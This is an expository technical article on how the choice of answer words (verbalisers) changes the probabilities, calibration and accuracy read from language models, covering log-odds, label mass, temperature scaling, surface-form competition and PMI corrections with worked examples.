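# How the choice of answer words changes the probabilities read from language models

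## Reading an answer from a language model's probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot composes its replies by drawing one piece at a time from these probabilities. Researchers who want to measure a model's answer to a question often don't draw a reply. Instead, they write a prompt and compare the probabilities of a few chosen words, such as " Yes" and " No", at the point where the reply would begin. This takes one pass through the network and gives them a graded number instead of a single word, and nobody has to interpret free text. Much of benchmark scoring, automatic grading and confidence estimation works this way.

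The method requires researchers to choose, before measuring anything, which words will stand for which answer. Instead of "Yes" and "No", they could use "True" and "False", "A" and "B", or 1 and 0. These choices give different probabilities and sometimes change which answer is most probable. A readout is any procedure that turns a model's output probabilities, or the internal activations behind them, into a score for an answer. The choice of words is part of the readout, even when a paper mentions it only in an appendix.

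### From logits to the probability of a string

Models work on tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, often including the space before it, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with separate probabilities. A rarer word takes several tokens.

The network condenses the text so far into a vector of activations, the hidden state. From this vector it computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit. Course notes from Calvin University describe the step as an ordinary classifier: the logit of a word is the dot product of a vector for that word and the vector for the context. Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

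$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, as *JET* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate answers, makes explicit. The probability of " Yes" therefore depends on the logits of thousands of tokens unrelated to the question. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own logits, because the denominator cancels: $p(v)/p(w) = e^{z_v - z_w}$. If the logit of " Yes" is one unit above that of " No", " Yes" is about 2.7 times as probable.

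For a string $y$ of several tokens, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose " affirmative" splits into two tokens, " affirm", with probability 0.02, and "ative", with probability 0.95 when it follows " affirm". The probability of the whole string is the product, 0.019. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying. They get these probabilities by feeding the string to the model and recording the probability of each token, without sampling any text.

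Each additional token multiplies the string's probability by a number no greater than one, so long strings tend to score low. To compensate, many benchmarks divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. The resulting score is no longer the logarithm of any probability the model assigned. A smaller complication is that, as *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) notes, more than one token sequence can produce the same word. The probability of the usual sequence is therefore a lower bound on the word's probability.

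### Verbalisers, label mass and log-odds

Lecture slides from Stanford University show the simplest way to classify text with a language model. The model receives the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is the more probable next word. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced the current terms for this method, using a model that fills a gap in a sentence. A pattern turns the input into a sentence with a gap, such as a restaurant review preceded by "It was ___." A verbaliser maps each class to one word in the model's vocabulary. For ratings of one to five stars, the words are terrible, bad, okay, good and great. A softmax over the model's scores for only those five words gives the probabilities of the five ratings.

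Later work loosened the rule of one word per class. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026), a method for explaining classifications of tabular data, assigns each class a set of tokens, so that "Yes" and " yes" both count, and adds up the probabilities of those that appear among the ten most probable tokens. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which each answer has a finite set of strings of any length. A verbaliser in this sense is the rule that assigns each possible answer the string or strings whose probability will represent it, and each of these strings is called a label.

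Write $\Sigma(a)$ for the labels of answer $a$. The answer's score is the logarithm of their summed probability:

$$S(a) = \log \sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} P(y \mid x)$$

(The sum is a true probability only if no label is the beginning of another, since "Yes" would otherwise cover "Yes, it is" as well.) Adding up $e^{S(a)}$ over all the answers gives the label mass, the total probability the model assigns to the labels under comparison. Dividing by the label mass gives the renormalised probability:

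$$q(a) = \frac{e^{S(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{S(b)}}$$

For two answers, positive and negative, there is a second way to express the same comparison. The log-odds are the difference of the two scores, $\delta = S(\text{pos}) - S(\text{neg})$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Zero means neither answer is ahead. To see that $\delta$ and $q$ carry the same information, divide the top and bottom of the fraction for $q(\text{pos})$ by $e^{S(\text{pos})}$:

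$$q(\text{pos}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \log \frac{q(\text{pos})}{1 - q(\text{pos})}$$

With two answers, the log-odds and the renormalised probability can each be computed from the other. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a renormalised probability of 0.88, and log-odds of −2 to 0.12. With three or more answers, the comparison needs a log-odds value for each remaining answer against a reference answer.

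Both forms discard the label mass. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 give $q = 0.60$, and so do 0.003 and 0.002, although in the second case the model would almost never write either word.

### One distribution, three readings

Suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is correct, and the model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.30 to " Yes", 0.20 to " No", 0.05 to " True", 0.10 to " False", and 0.35 to all other tokens combined. This distribution gives the following results under three verbalisers.

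| Verbaliser | Positive | Negative | Label mass | Renormalised probability of positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| True / False | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| Both pooled | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.15 |

A single run of the model on one prompt gives three different results. The statement comes out as probably correct with Yes and No, probably incorrect with True and False, and about equally likely to be either with the pooled sets. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, and the formulas give no basis for treating any one result as the model's real opinion.

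The pooled figure is an average of the other two, weighted by label mass. The 0.60 from Yes and No has weight 0.50, and the 0.33 from True and False has weight 0.15. Pooling therefore gives more weight to the words the prompt already favours. A large label mass shows that the words suit the prompt, but not that the split between them reflects the question, so trusting Yes and No more here is reasonable only as a rule of thumb. The positive answer's probability is also spread over two words in this example, which is called surface-form competition, and a readout that counts only one of them misses the probability on the other.

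Renormalising can discard useful information, at least when following a small model through training. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring 26 small models at successive points in their training. They wanted scores that rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance, and rank the models consistently. On these criteria, the probability of the correct answer without renormalisation won 93% of its pairwise comparisons with other metrics. On three larger models, it won 63%. The direct comparison with the renormalised probability covered only the Norwegian tasks.

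### Labels and prompts usually change together

The worked example changes only the labels, which published comparisons seldom do. A prompt normally includes an instruction on how to answer, and that instruction changes with the answer words. In *System1-Arena* (2026), multiple-choice prompts end with a request for the label of one option, yes/no prompts with "Reply yes or no.", and rating prompts with a request for the number of one level. When Zhang and colleagues tested a change of answer words by replacing "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", they also changed the required last line from "Verdict:" to "Decision:".

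The confound is larger in benchmarks. Qian and colleagues distinguish a cloze format, where the model scores the full text of each option without the alternatives in the prompt, from a multiple-choice format, where the prompt lists the options and the model scores only the letters A to D. Switching from cloze to multiple choice changes the labels being scored and also gives the model more information.

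A different result in such a comparison can therefore have two causes. The new prompt may have changed the model's next-token distribution, or the new verbaliser may have produced different label probabilities from a similar distribution. Prompt wording alone can change accuracy considerably. Schick and Schütze kept the five rating words fixed for the restaurant reviews and varied only the sentence around the gap. Before any training on the task, accuracy averaged 33.8% over four patterns and reached 40.8% with the best of them.

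Separating the effects of the prompt and the verbaliser takes a crossed design, in which each prompt is tested with each verbaliser. Schick and Schütze used one for a task about whether one sentence implies another, combining each of two patterns with both the labels Wrong/Right/Maybe and the labels No/Yes/Maybe. Without a crossed design, even a large difference in results is hard to attribute to one cause. Qian and colleagues describe two evaluation setups that rank six Norwegian models largely in reverse, with a Kendall correlation of −0.6, which for six models without ties means that the setups disagree on 12 of the 15 pairs. But the setups differ in format, metric, length correction, rescaling and averaging. The reversal shows that measurement choices can together change a ranking substantially, but not how much of the change is due to the labels.

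### Judging the scores: calibration, ranking and temperature

Confidence scores should match how often the answers are correct, and, as a separate matter, they should be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model gives ten answers. It has confidence 0.9 in five of them, of which four are correct, and confidence 0.6 in the other five, of which two are correct.

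Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. This model is overconfident, since the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 80% of the time and those it gives 0.6 are right 40% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Here the groups are equal in size and the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, a choice that authors rarely justify.

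The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At confidence 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a correct one. The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.225.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The positive cases can be correct answers, as here, or questions whose true answer is "yes". The example has 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A score with no information about which cases are positive has an AUROC of 0.5.

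These measures can disagree sharply. If the model had confidence 0.6 in all ten answers, of which six are correct, ECE would be a perfect zero, while AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the Brier score would worsen to 0.24. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in practice. When they asked a small model to state its confidence in each answer, the ECE was 0.07, but the stated confidence was not far from random guessing at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A classifier they trained on the model's hidden states had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of about 0.88. The classifier's score is far more useful for deciding which answers a person should check, and its poor calibration is easier to fix than the poor ranking of the stated confidence.

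The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular by showing that it often beats more elaborate ones. One chooses the $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability on a set of questions with known answers. With two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$. In the example, $T = 2$ turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55. ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.213, while AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order has not changed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the method works equally well from probabilities when the logits are unavailable. They also prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted answer.

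That guarantee also means that temperature cannot bring two readings on opposite sides of 0.5 to the same side. In the earlier example, $T = 2$ moves the Yes/No reading from 0.60 to 0.55 and the True/False reading from 0.33 to 0.41, so they are closer but still on opposite sides. Adding a constant to the log-odds can move a reading across 0.5. For example, adding 1.10 to the True/False log-odds raises that reading from 0.33 to 0.60. Adding the same constant for every question changes which answers win and how well calibrated they are, but it does not change an AUROC computed on the log-odds, because the questions stay in the same order. An evaluation that reports only AUROC will therefore miss a model's fixed preference for one label over another.

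Many evaluations report no calibration measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration measures.

### Where such readouts are in use

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the oldest large-scale use of this method. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) follows common practice in scoring tests such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond. It uses the probabilities of the answer options when the model answers without reasoning first, and the text of the final line when the model reasons first. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) compares option probabilities for models with public weights but parses written answers for closed models, because their logits are unavailable. In the tests of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), probability scoring gave markedly lower results than written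 answers on every multiple-choice benchmark, so a table that mixes the two methods this way puts the open models at a disadvantage.

A second use is in model judges, which are language models that grade their own output or that of other models. *ReGround* (2026) has a model decide whether a passage helps to address a reviewer's comment, and takes the probability of A divided by the summed probabilities of A and B as the relevance score. It calls this score calibrated, though renormalising only makes the two probabilities sum to one. Judges that award marks use digits. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reads the log-probabilities of 1 to 5 at the position of the mark. One of its judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns only the twenty most probable tokens, so the paper assigns a probability of 0.00001 to any digit missing from that list.

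Reading a judge's probabilities can separate correct from wrong solutions much better than reading its written verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models check their own solutions to mathematics problems. For one of them, Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems, the renormalised probability of YES separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the written YES or NO. The written verdict is the same whether the probability of YES is just over one half or close to one, so it cannot rank solutions that receive the same verdict.

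Confidence estimates often use the probability of the answer the model wrote, and the result depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch averaged token log-probabilities over the short answer field of a structured reply and got an AUROC of 0.80. When they averaged over the whole reply, including formatting and explanation, the AUROC fell to 0.64. More recently, Zhang and colleagues track an answer while the model is still reasoning by recomputing the log-odds of yes against no after every token, starting long before the model states its verdict.

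## Surface-form competition: one answer, several strings

A model may put most of its probability on the right answer but very little on the listed wording of that answer, because other wordings receive some of the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and illustrated it with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle".

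A person compares the four options and picks "Whirlpool bath". A model that scores the text of each option, without a list of options in its prompt, spreads its probability over every possible continuation. "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" are also good answers and are far more common phrases, so they take most of the probability for a bath and leave less for "Whirlpool bath". If "Puddle" has fewer competing phrases with the same meaning, it can score higher than "Whirlpool bath".

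Rewording the correct answer can produce the same kind of error. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When Holtzman and colleagues kept the question the same but replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", which has the same meaning, GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

Synonyms almost certainly split probability between them. The disputed part of the hypothesis is that this split often causes models to answer incorrectly, so that multiple-choice scores understate their ability. A higher score under a new scoring rule doesn't prove this, because the rule can help for other reasons.

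### Measuring the competition and limiting its effect

Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, defined the amount of competition directly. Let $L$ be the set of listed options and $G_\ell$ the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The competition on question $x$ is

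$$\text{SFC}(x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

Each term is the total probability of all the strings that express an option, minus the probability of the listed string. If the listed string "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.04, and its synonyms "bathtub" and "bath" have 0.30 and 0.10, the term is 0.44 − 0.04 = 0.40. Without competition between strings, the predicted option would be the one with the largest total $P(G_\ell \mid x)$.

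Nobody can compute this in general, because it requires a complete list of synonyms for every option, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens contains many partial ones. But the lost probability has to be somewhere outside the listed options, which gives an upper limit:

$$0 \le \text{SFC}(x) \le 1 - M(x)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the label mass of the listed options. From this Wiegreffe and colleagues derived a test for whether competition could have changed the prediction at all. Call the probabilities of the two leading options $p_1$ and $p_2$. Restoring the synonyms can only add to an option's probability, so the leader's total is at least $p_1$. No other option can gain more than the whole of the outside probability, so its total is at most $p_2 + (1 - M)$. The leader therefore stays ahead whenever

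$$1 - M(x) < p_1 - p_2$$

Their example gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for all other strings, which is less than the 0.20 gap between the two answers. Even if all of the 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

If we write $M$ as the sum of the options' probabilities, the $p_2$ terms cancel and the condition becomes $2p_1 + p_3 + p_4 + \ldots > 1$. With two options, the leader must have more than half of all the probability. With more options, it can have much less. For example, four options at 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 meet the condition because they sum to 1, which leaves no probability for synonyms outside the list. The earlier Yes/No example, with 0.30 and 0.20, does not meet it, because half of the probability lies outside the two labels and the gap between them is only 0.10.

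The derivation assumes that no string is a synonym of two options and that no option is the beginning of another. It applies to plain probabilities, not to scores divided by length. More importantly, passing the test rules out an effect of competition on that prediction, but failing it doesn't establish one, since the outside probability may belong to synonyms or to continuations that don't answer the question.

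### Dividing by a generic probability

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more probable one thing becomes once another is known. Applied here, it compares an option's probability after the question with its probability when the question is missing. The natural choice for the second quantity would be the probability of the option with no context, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to produce such estimates, and the values varied wildly. Domain-conditional PMI therefore uses a short generic prompt $d$ that fits the task, usually the last few words of the full prompt:

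$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(\ell) = \log \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(\ell \mid d)}$$

For CommonsenseQA the generic prompt is "the answer is:". For questions about causes it is just "because". The option with the highest ratio wins.

Suppose the question gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.04 and "puddle" 0.06, so that plain scoring picks the puddle. After the generic prompt the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.004. The ratios are

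$$\frac{0.04}{0.001} = 40, \qquad \frac{0.06}{0.004} = 15$$

and the order reverses. The question made the bath forty times as probable as it was before and the puddle only fifteen times. In log-odds of bath against puddle, the question gives −0.41 and the generic prompt −1.39. The correction subtracts the second number from the first, leaving +0.98.

This calculation does not involve "bathtub". The two options total 0.10, and the other 0.90 could be on any other strings. The table shows three possibilities, all of which produce the same ratios of 40 and 15.

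| Where the other 0.90 lies | Total for bath | Total for puddle | Larger total | Choice by PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 on "bathtub" and "bath", the rest on unrelated text | 0.44 | 0.06 | bath | bath |
| All on unrelated text | 0.04 | 0.06 | puddle | bath |
| 0.40 on "pool of rainwater" and similar, the rest on unrelated text | 0.04 | 0.46 | puddle | bath |

Competition hides the right answer only in the top row. The middle row has no competition, and in the bottom row the synonyms of the wrong answer lose probability. PMI picks the bath, the correct answer for someone who wants to submerge himself, in every row because it discounts a phrase that was already common. A gain in accuracy from PMI is therefore not evidence that synonyms had been taking probability from the right answer.

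A better argument for the method starts by writing an option's probability as the total probability of its meaning times the share of that total that goes to the listed string. If "whirlpool bath" takes one eleventh of the bath total after both the question and the generic prompt, the share cancels in the ratio, which removes the effect of competition between wordings. The method then compares how much more probable the question has made a bath with how much more probable it has made a puddle. It selects the meaning whose probability rose by the largest factor, which may not be the most probable meaning. The two are guaranteed to match only if the generic prompt makes all the meanings equally likely. The shares may well also differ between the two prompts, since a question in formal language can favour different synonyms from a casual one.

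Wiegreffe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Ranking options by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by $P(x \mid \ell)$, the probability of the question given the answer. This stops strings for the same answer from competing for probability, but makes questions compete instead. When an option answers many questions, the probability conditional on that option is spread over all of them, so its score is artificially low.

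If every question has the same labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and the same generic prompt, domain-conditional PMI subtracts the same number from the log-odds each time. It can undo a label preference, but it can't adjust for how much probability synonyms took on a particular question. *kNN-Prompt* (2022) used domain-conditional PMI in this way, with the labels "great" and "terrible" for reviews. Contextual calibration, a similar method, divides by the label probabilities for an empty or meaningless input.

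### The evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and four of GPT-3, from 2.7 to 175 billion. On 16 test sets drawn from 13 datasets, they compared PMI with plain probability, average log-probability per token, and the generic probability alone, which ignores the question. PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, switching from plain probability to PMI raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

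Some of the gains were on tasks with fixed labels. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, PMI raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5% to 80.0%. The correction is the same for every review, so this improvement comes from shifting the balance between the two label words, not from recovering probability from synonyms. The gain also varied with the prompt. Over fifteen prompts for this task, the same model averaged 59.5% with plain probability and 67.9% with PMI, with standard deviations above 10 points.

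PMI was not consistently the best method on three of the datasets. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and its wrong options often sound odd even on their own. PMI discounts how natural an option sounds, so it loses this useful clue. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with average log-probability. On the easy part of the ARC science test, plain probability did best, with 73.5% against 63.3% for PMI, possibly because many correct answers are stock phrases. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and in general the models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

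The most direct test of the hypothesis used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The researchers reversed the item, so the model saw either "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and they scored the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each. Because only one string is scored, the options no longer compete with their own synonyms. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain scoring, reversing the items should have raised that accuracy to about the level that PMI reached on the original items.

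| Accuracy on COPA | Plain probability | Plain probability, reversed items | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 69.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 79.2% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 85.2% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Average of all eight models | 71.9% | 72.7% | 74.8% |

Reversing the items raised accuracy in four of the eight models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, including the largest. On average, it recovered less than a third of PMI's advantage. These results are too weak to support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition was the main reason plain scoring lagged behind. They don't refute the hypothesis either, because the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy and hidden part of the benefit.

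Scoring the question given each answer option, rather than the option given the question, makes the result less dependent on wording. Changing the option "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered its log-probability from about −16 to about −20, which makes it roughly 55 times less probable. When the question was scored instead, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

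Later work made it possible to score questions given answers on any dataset. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on text in reverse order, so that the models could start from an answer and compute the probability of the question before it. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same data, the reverse models did better on 4 of 11 tasks, and this pattern held across model sizes and training sets. In one pair, the reverse model scored 30% on TruthfulQA against the ordinary model's 20%, but the ordinary model did better on HellaSwag (61% against 46%) and ARC (54% against 44%).

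If competition were the main obstacle in multiple-choice scoring, reversal should have helped more widely, and the researchers say that competition alone can't explain the results. The comparison is imperfect because the reversed models were 2 to 2.5% worse at predicting text in training. That difference is small compared with the 15-point loss on HellaSwag, though its effect may vary by task.

### When label mass rises and accuracy does not

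A more obvious way to reduce competition is to tell the model which wordings are allowed. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared three prompt formats: the question alone, the question with the options listed as text, and the question with lettered options. They scored the full text of each option for the first two formats and only the letter for the third. They also varied the number of solved examples at the start of the prompt from zero to eight.

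Three of the six models, OPT 30B and OpenAI's curie and davinci, were trained only to predict text. The other three, davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003, had further training, including in following instructions. The table gives results on 1,140 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with one solved example in each prompt. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

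| Model | Label mass, question alone | Accuracy, question alone | Label mass, lettered options | Accuracy, lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 33.9% | 97.9% | 27.3% |
| curie | 2.6% | 34.2% | 98.5% | 26.4% |
| davinci | 4.4% | 38.5% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 38.1% | 97.6% | 40.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 34.2% | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% | 65.3% |

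With lettered options, label mass rose to almost 100% in every model. Accuracy went up by 18 to 20 points in two models, changed little in another two, and fell nearly to chance in OPT 30B and curie. The bound ruled out any effect of competition on at least 78% of the questions for each model, and on all of them for text-davinci-003. So competition can't be why OPT 30B and curie did so badly, and apparently they could not use the lettered list.

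The lettered format changes both the prompt and the labels. Listing the options as text changes only the prompt, since the scored strings are the same as for the question alone, but it can still lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA with one solved example, it raised OPT 30B's label mass from 1.6% to 76% and lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 35.4%. The same change raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8%.

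A further experiment helps explain why label mass and accuracy don't always rise together. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed only the answer options, without the question, which raised label mass on MMLU from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised label mass by only about 3 more points, but accuracy by about 12. The options show the model which strings are acceptable, and the question determines how the probability is divided among them.

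Competition may still matter when the prompt contains the question without the options. In that format, the bound held for fewer than 4% of the MMLU questions with one example, so competition could have changed many answers, though nobody knows how often it did. The results rule out using label mass as a stand-in for accuracy. They also suggest that competition matters less for instruction-tuned models when the prompt lists the options, which is how most multiple-choice benchmarks now present questions.

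In the same experiments, PMI raised MMLU accuracy for all six models when the prompt gave the question without answer options, by between 1 and 6 points with one solved example. When the prompt listed lettered options, PMI lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 52.9% for text-davinci-003 and from 54.3% to 38.3% for FLAN-T5. In that case, PMI divided by the probability of each letter after the generic prompt "Answer:", which listed no options, and there is little reason to think that this is the right divisor. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend PMI without listed options for models trained only to predict text, and lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

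### Adding up the synonyms

The most direct remedy for surface-form competition is to add the probabilities of synonymous answers, which is easy when the list of answers is short and fixed in advance. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes a medical case in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgment. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 with one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 with a rewording that contains the same information. The more probable phrase changes, but the total is 0.60 both times.

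A total can still be misleading if the listed phrases have little probability between them. Dixon proves that if mistakes in the list and in the computed probabilities add up to $e$, and the label mass is at least $m$, with $e$ smaller than $m$, then the absolute errors in the renormalised probabilities sum to at most $2e/m$ over all the answers. With $e = 0.03$ and $m = 0.80$, this limit is 0.075. With $m = 0.20$, it rises to 0.30, because dividing by a small label mass magnifies the errors. Dixon also treats the total as a measurement that still needs calibration, rather than as the probability that the patient's case is urgent.

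When answers are open-ended, it is difficult to list all the strings that express the same answer. A model asked about a coin may reply "heads" or "the coin landed on heads". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that grouping strings by meaning works in simple cases like this one but is hard to generalise. One solution is to sample whole answers and group those. Another is to take synonyms from the model's own vocabulary.

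In *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners*, Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) add up the logits of several tokens for each class name. They choose the tokens whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, are most similar to the class name's, and give closer neighbours more weight. They measure similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In RoBERTa-large, the nearest neighbours of " sports" are " Sports" (0.77), " sport" (0.75) and " sporting" (0.68). Average accuracy over four classification datasets was 90.0%, compared with 82.7% for label words chosen by people, though the researchers report the best result over several neighbourhood sizes.

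A weighted sum of logits is not the logarithm of a summed probability, so using one doesn't strictly recover lost probability. On a set of news topics, Zhao and colleagues also tried adding probabilities, which worked worse than adding logits with few neighbours and better with more than 30. The best result came from logits with 12 neighbours. *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2024) also starts from the observation that a topic's probability is spread over several words. It adds embedding neighbours to a hand-written verbaliser before training the model on a few examples.

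The most recent version is Semantic Softmax, which Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, designed to improve calibration as well as accuracy. Their argument is that renormalising over a few labels discards the "silent vote" of the synonyms and so makes the model overconfident. The method first takes the $K$ most probable next tokens, without restricting them to labels. It then compares the embedding of each token $v$ with that of each label $\ell$ and gives the pair a weight:

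$$w(v, \ell) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(v, \ell) - \tau\big)$$

The method ignores tokens with a similarity below the threshold $\tau$. It then multiplies each remaining token's probability by its weight, adds up the products for each label, and divides each label's total by the sum of the totals for all labels. The main experiments use $K = 50$ and $\tau = 0.8$.

Suppose the labels are " joy" and " sadness", with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. The model also gives " delight" 0.04 and " sorrow" 0.16. Each synonym has a similarity of 0.85 to its own label, and its similarity to the other label is not above the threshold. Ordinary renormalisation gives joy 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. Semantic Softmax multiplies a label's probability by 0.20 and a synonym's by 0.05, so a close synonym counts only a quarter as much as the label itself. Joy scores 0.020 + 0.002 and sadness 0.004 + 0.008, which gives joy 0.65 after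 renormalisation. Adding the full probabilities instead would give joy 0.14 and sadness 0.18, so sadness would win.

In this example, counting the synonyms lowers the model's confidence because they favour the opposite answer from the labels. If they had favoured the same answer more strongly than the labels do, counting them would have raised it. Discarding synonyms changes a renormalised probability only when their probability is split between the answers in a different ratio from that of the labels, and the change can understate the model's confidence as well as overstate it.

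### Results, and the problem of opposites

Badhe and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on two English datasets: GoEmotions, which sorts Reddit comments into 28 emotion categories, and a subset of Civil Comments that human raters disagreed about when judging toxicity. On GoEmotions, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.574 to 0.069. On Civil Comments, it fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.10 in all four combinations of model and dataset. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, also rose in all four. The Brier score improved less, for example from 0.571 to 0.517 for Qwen on Civil Comments.

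The improvement in ECE is very large, but the paper's test of different thresholds raises doubts about its source. The results are almost identical at thresholds of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, probably because no neighbour is that similar to a label, so only the labels themselves count. If so, every label has the same weight, the weights cancel, and the formula reduces to ordinary renormalisation over the labels among the top $K$ tokens. With $K = 1000$, which should include most labels, ECE is about 0.20 at these thresholds and 0.116 at 0.80.

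On this reading, the neighbours reduce ECE by roughly 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.50 in the main results. The threshold test matches none of the main results exactly and probably used a different sample, which may explain some of the difference. At $K = 50$, the setting of the main experiments, macro-F1 was slightly higher with the high thresholds than with 0.80, which is some evidence against the claim that neighbours improve classification.

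Another problem is that a word's nearest neighbours can include its opposites. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. People, days and feelings, for example, can all be happy or sad. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) notes that in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the words closest to "small" include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reviews evidence that modern models' embeddings still have this problem and that a similarity threshold is an unreliable way to find synonyms.

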